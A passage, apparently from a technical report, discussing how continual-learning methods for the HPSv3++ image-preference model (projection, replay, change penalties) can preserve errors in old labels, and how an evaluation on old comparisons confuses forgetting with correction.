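All of these methods assume that the old judgements are worth keeping. The annotators for HPSv3++ were told to mark down over-smoothed skin. If earlier judges had liked it, the new comparisons would train the model to reverse that preference, and projection would remove the correction as a conflict.

Mislabelled old pairs can strongly influence projection. If the model ranks a pair correctly by 5 points but the label is wrong, that pair weighs about 150 times as much in the reference gradient as it would with the right label. Replay has the same weakness. A penalty on changed predictions does not use the old labels, but it preserves the old model's mistakes, including those the labels would have corrected.

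The test on old comparisons cannot distinguish forgetting from correction either, because it counts every disagreement with the old labels as an error. Some of the 1.1-point fall may therefore come from corrections. The developers could check this by asking their current annotators to judge the old test pairs on which the model changed its answer.
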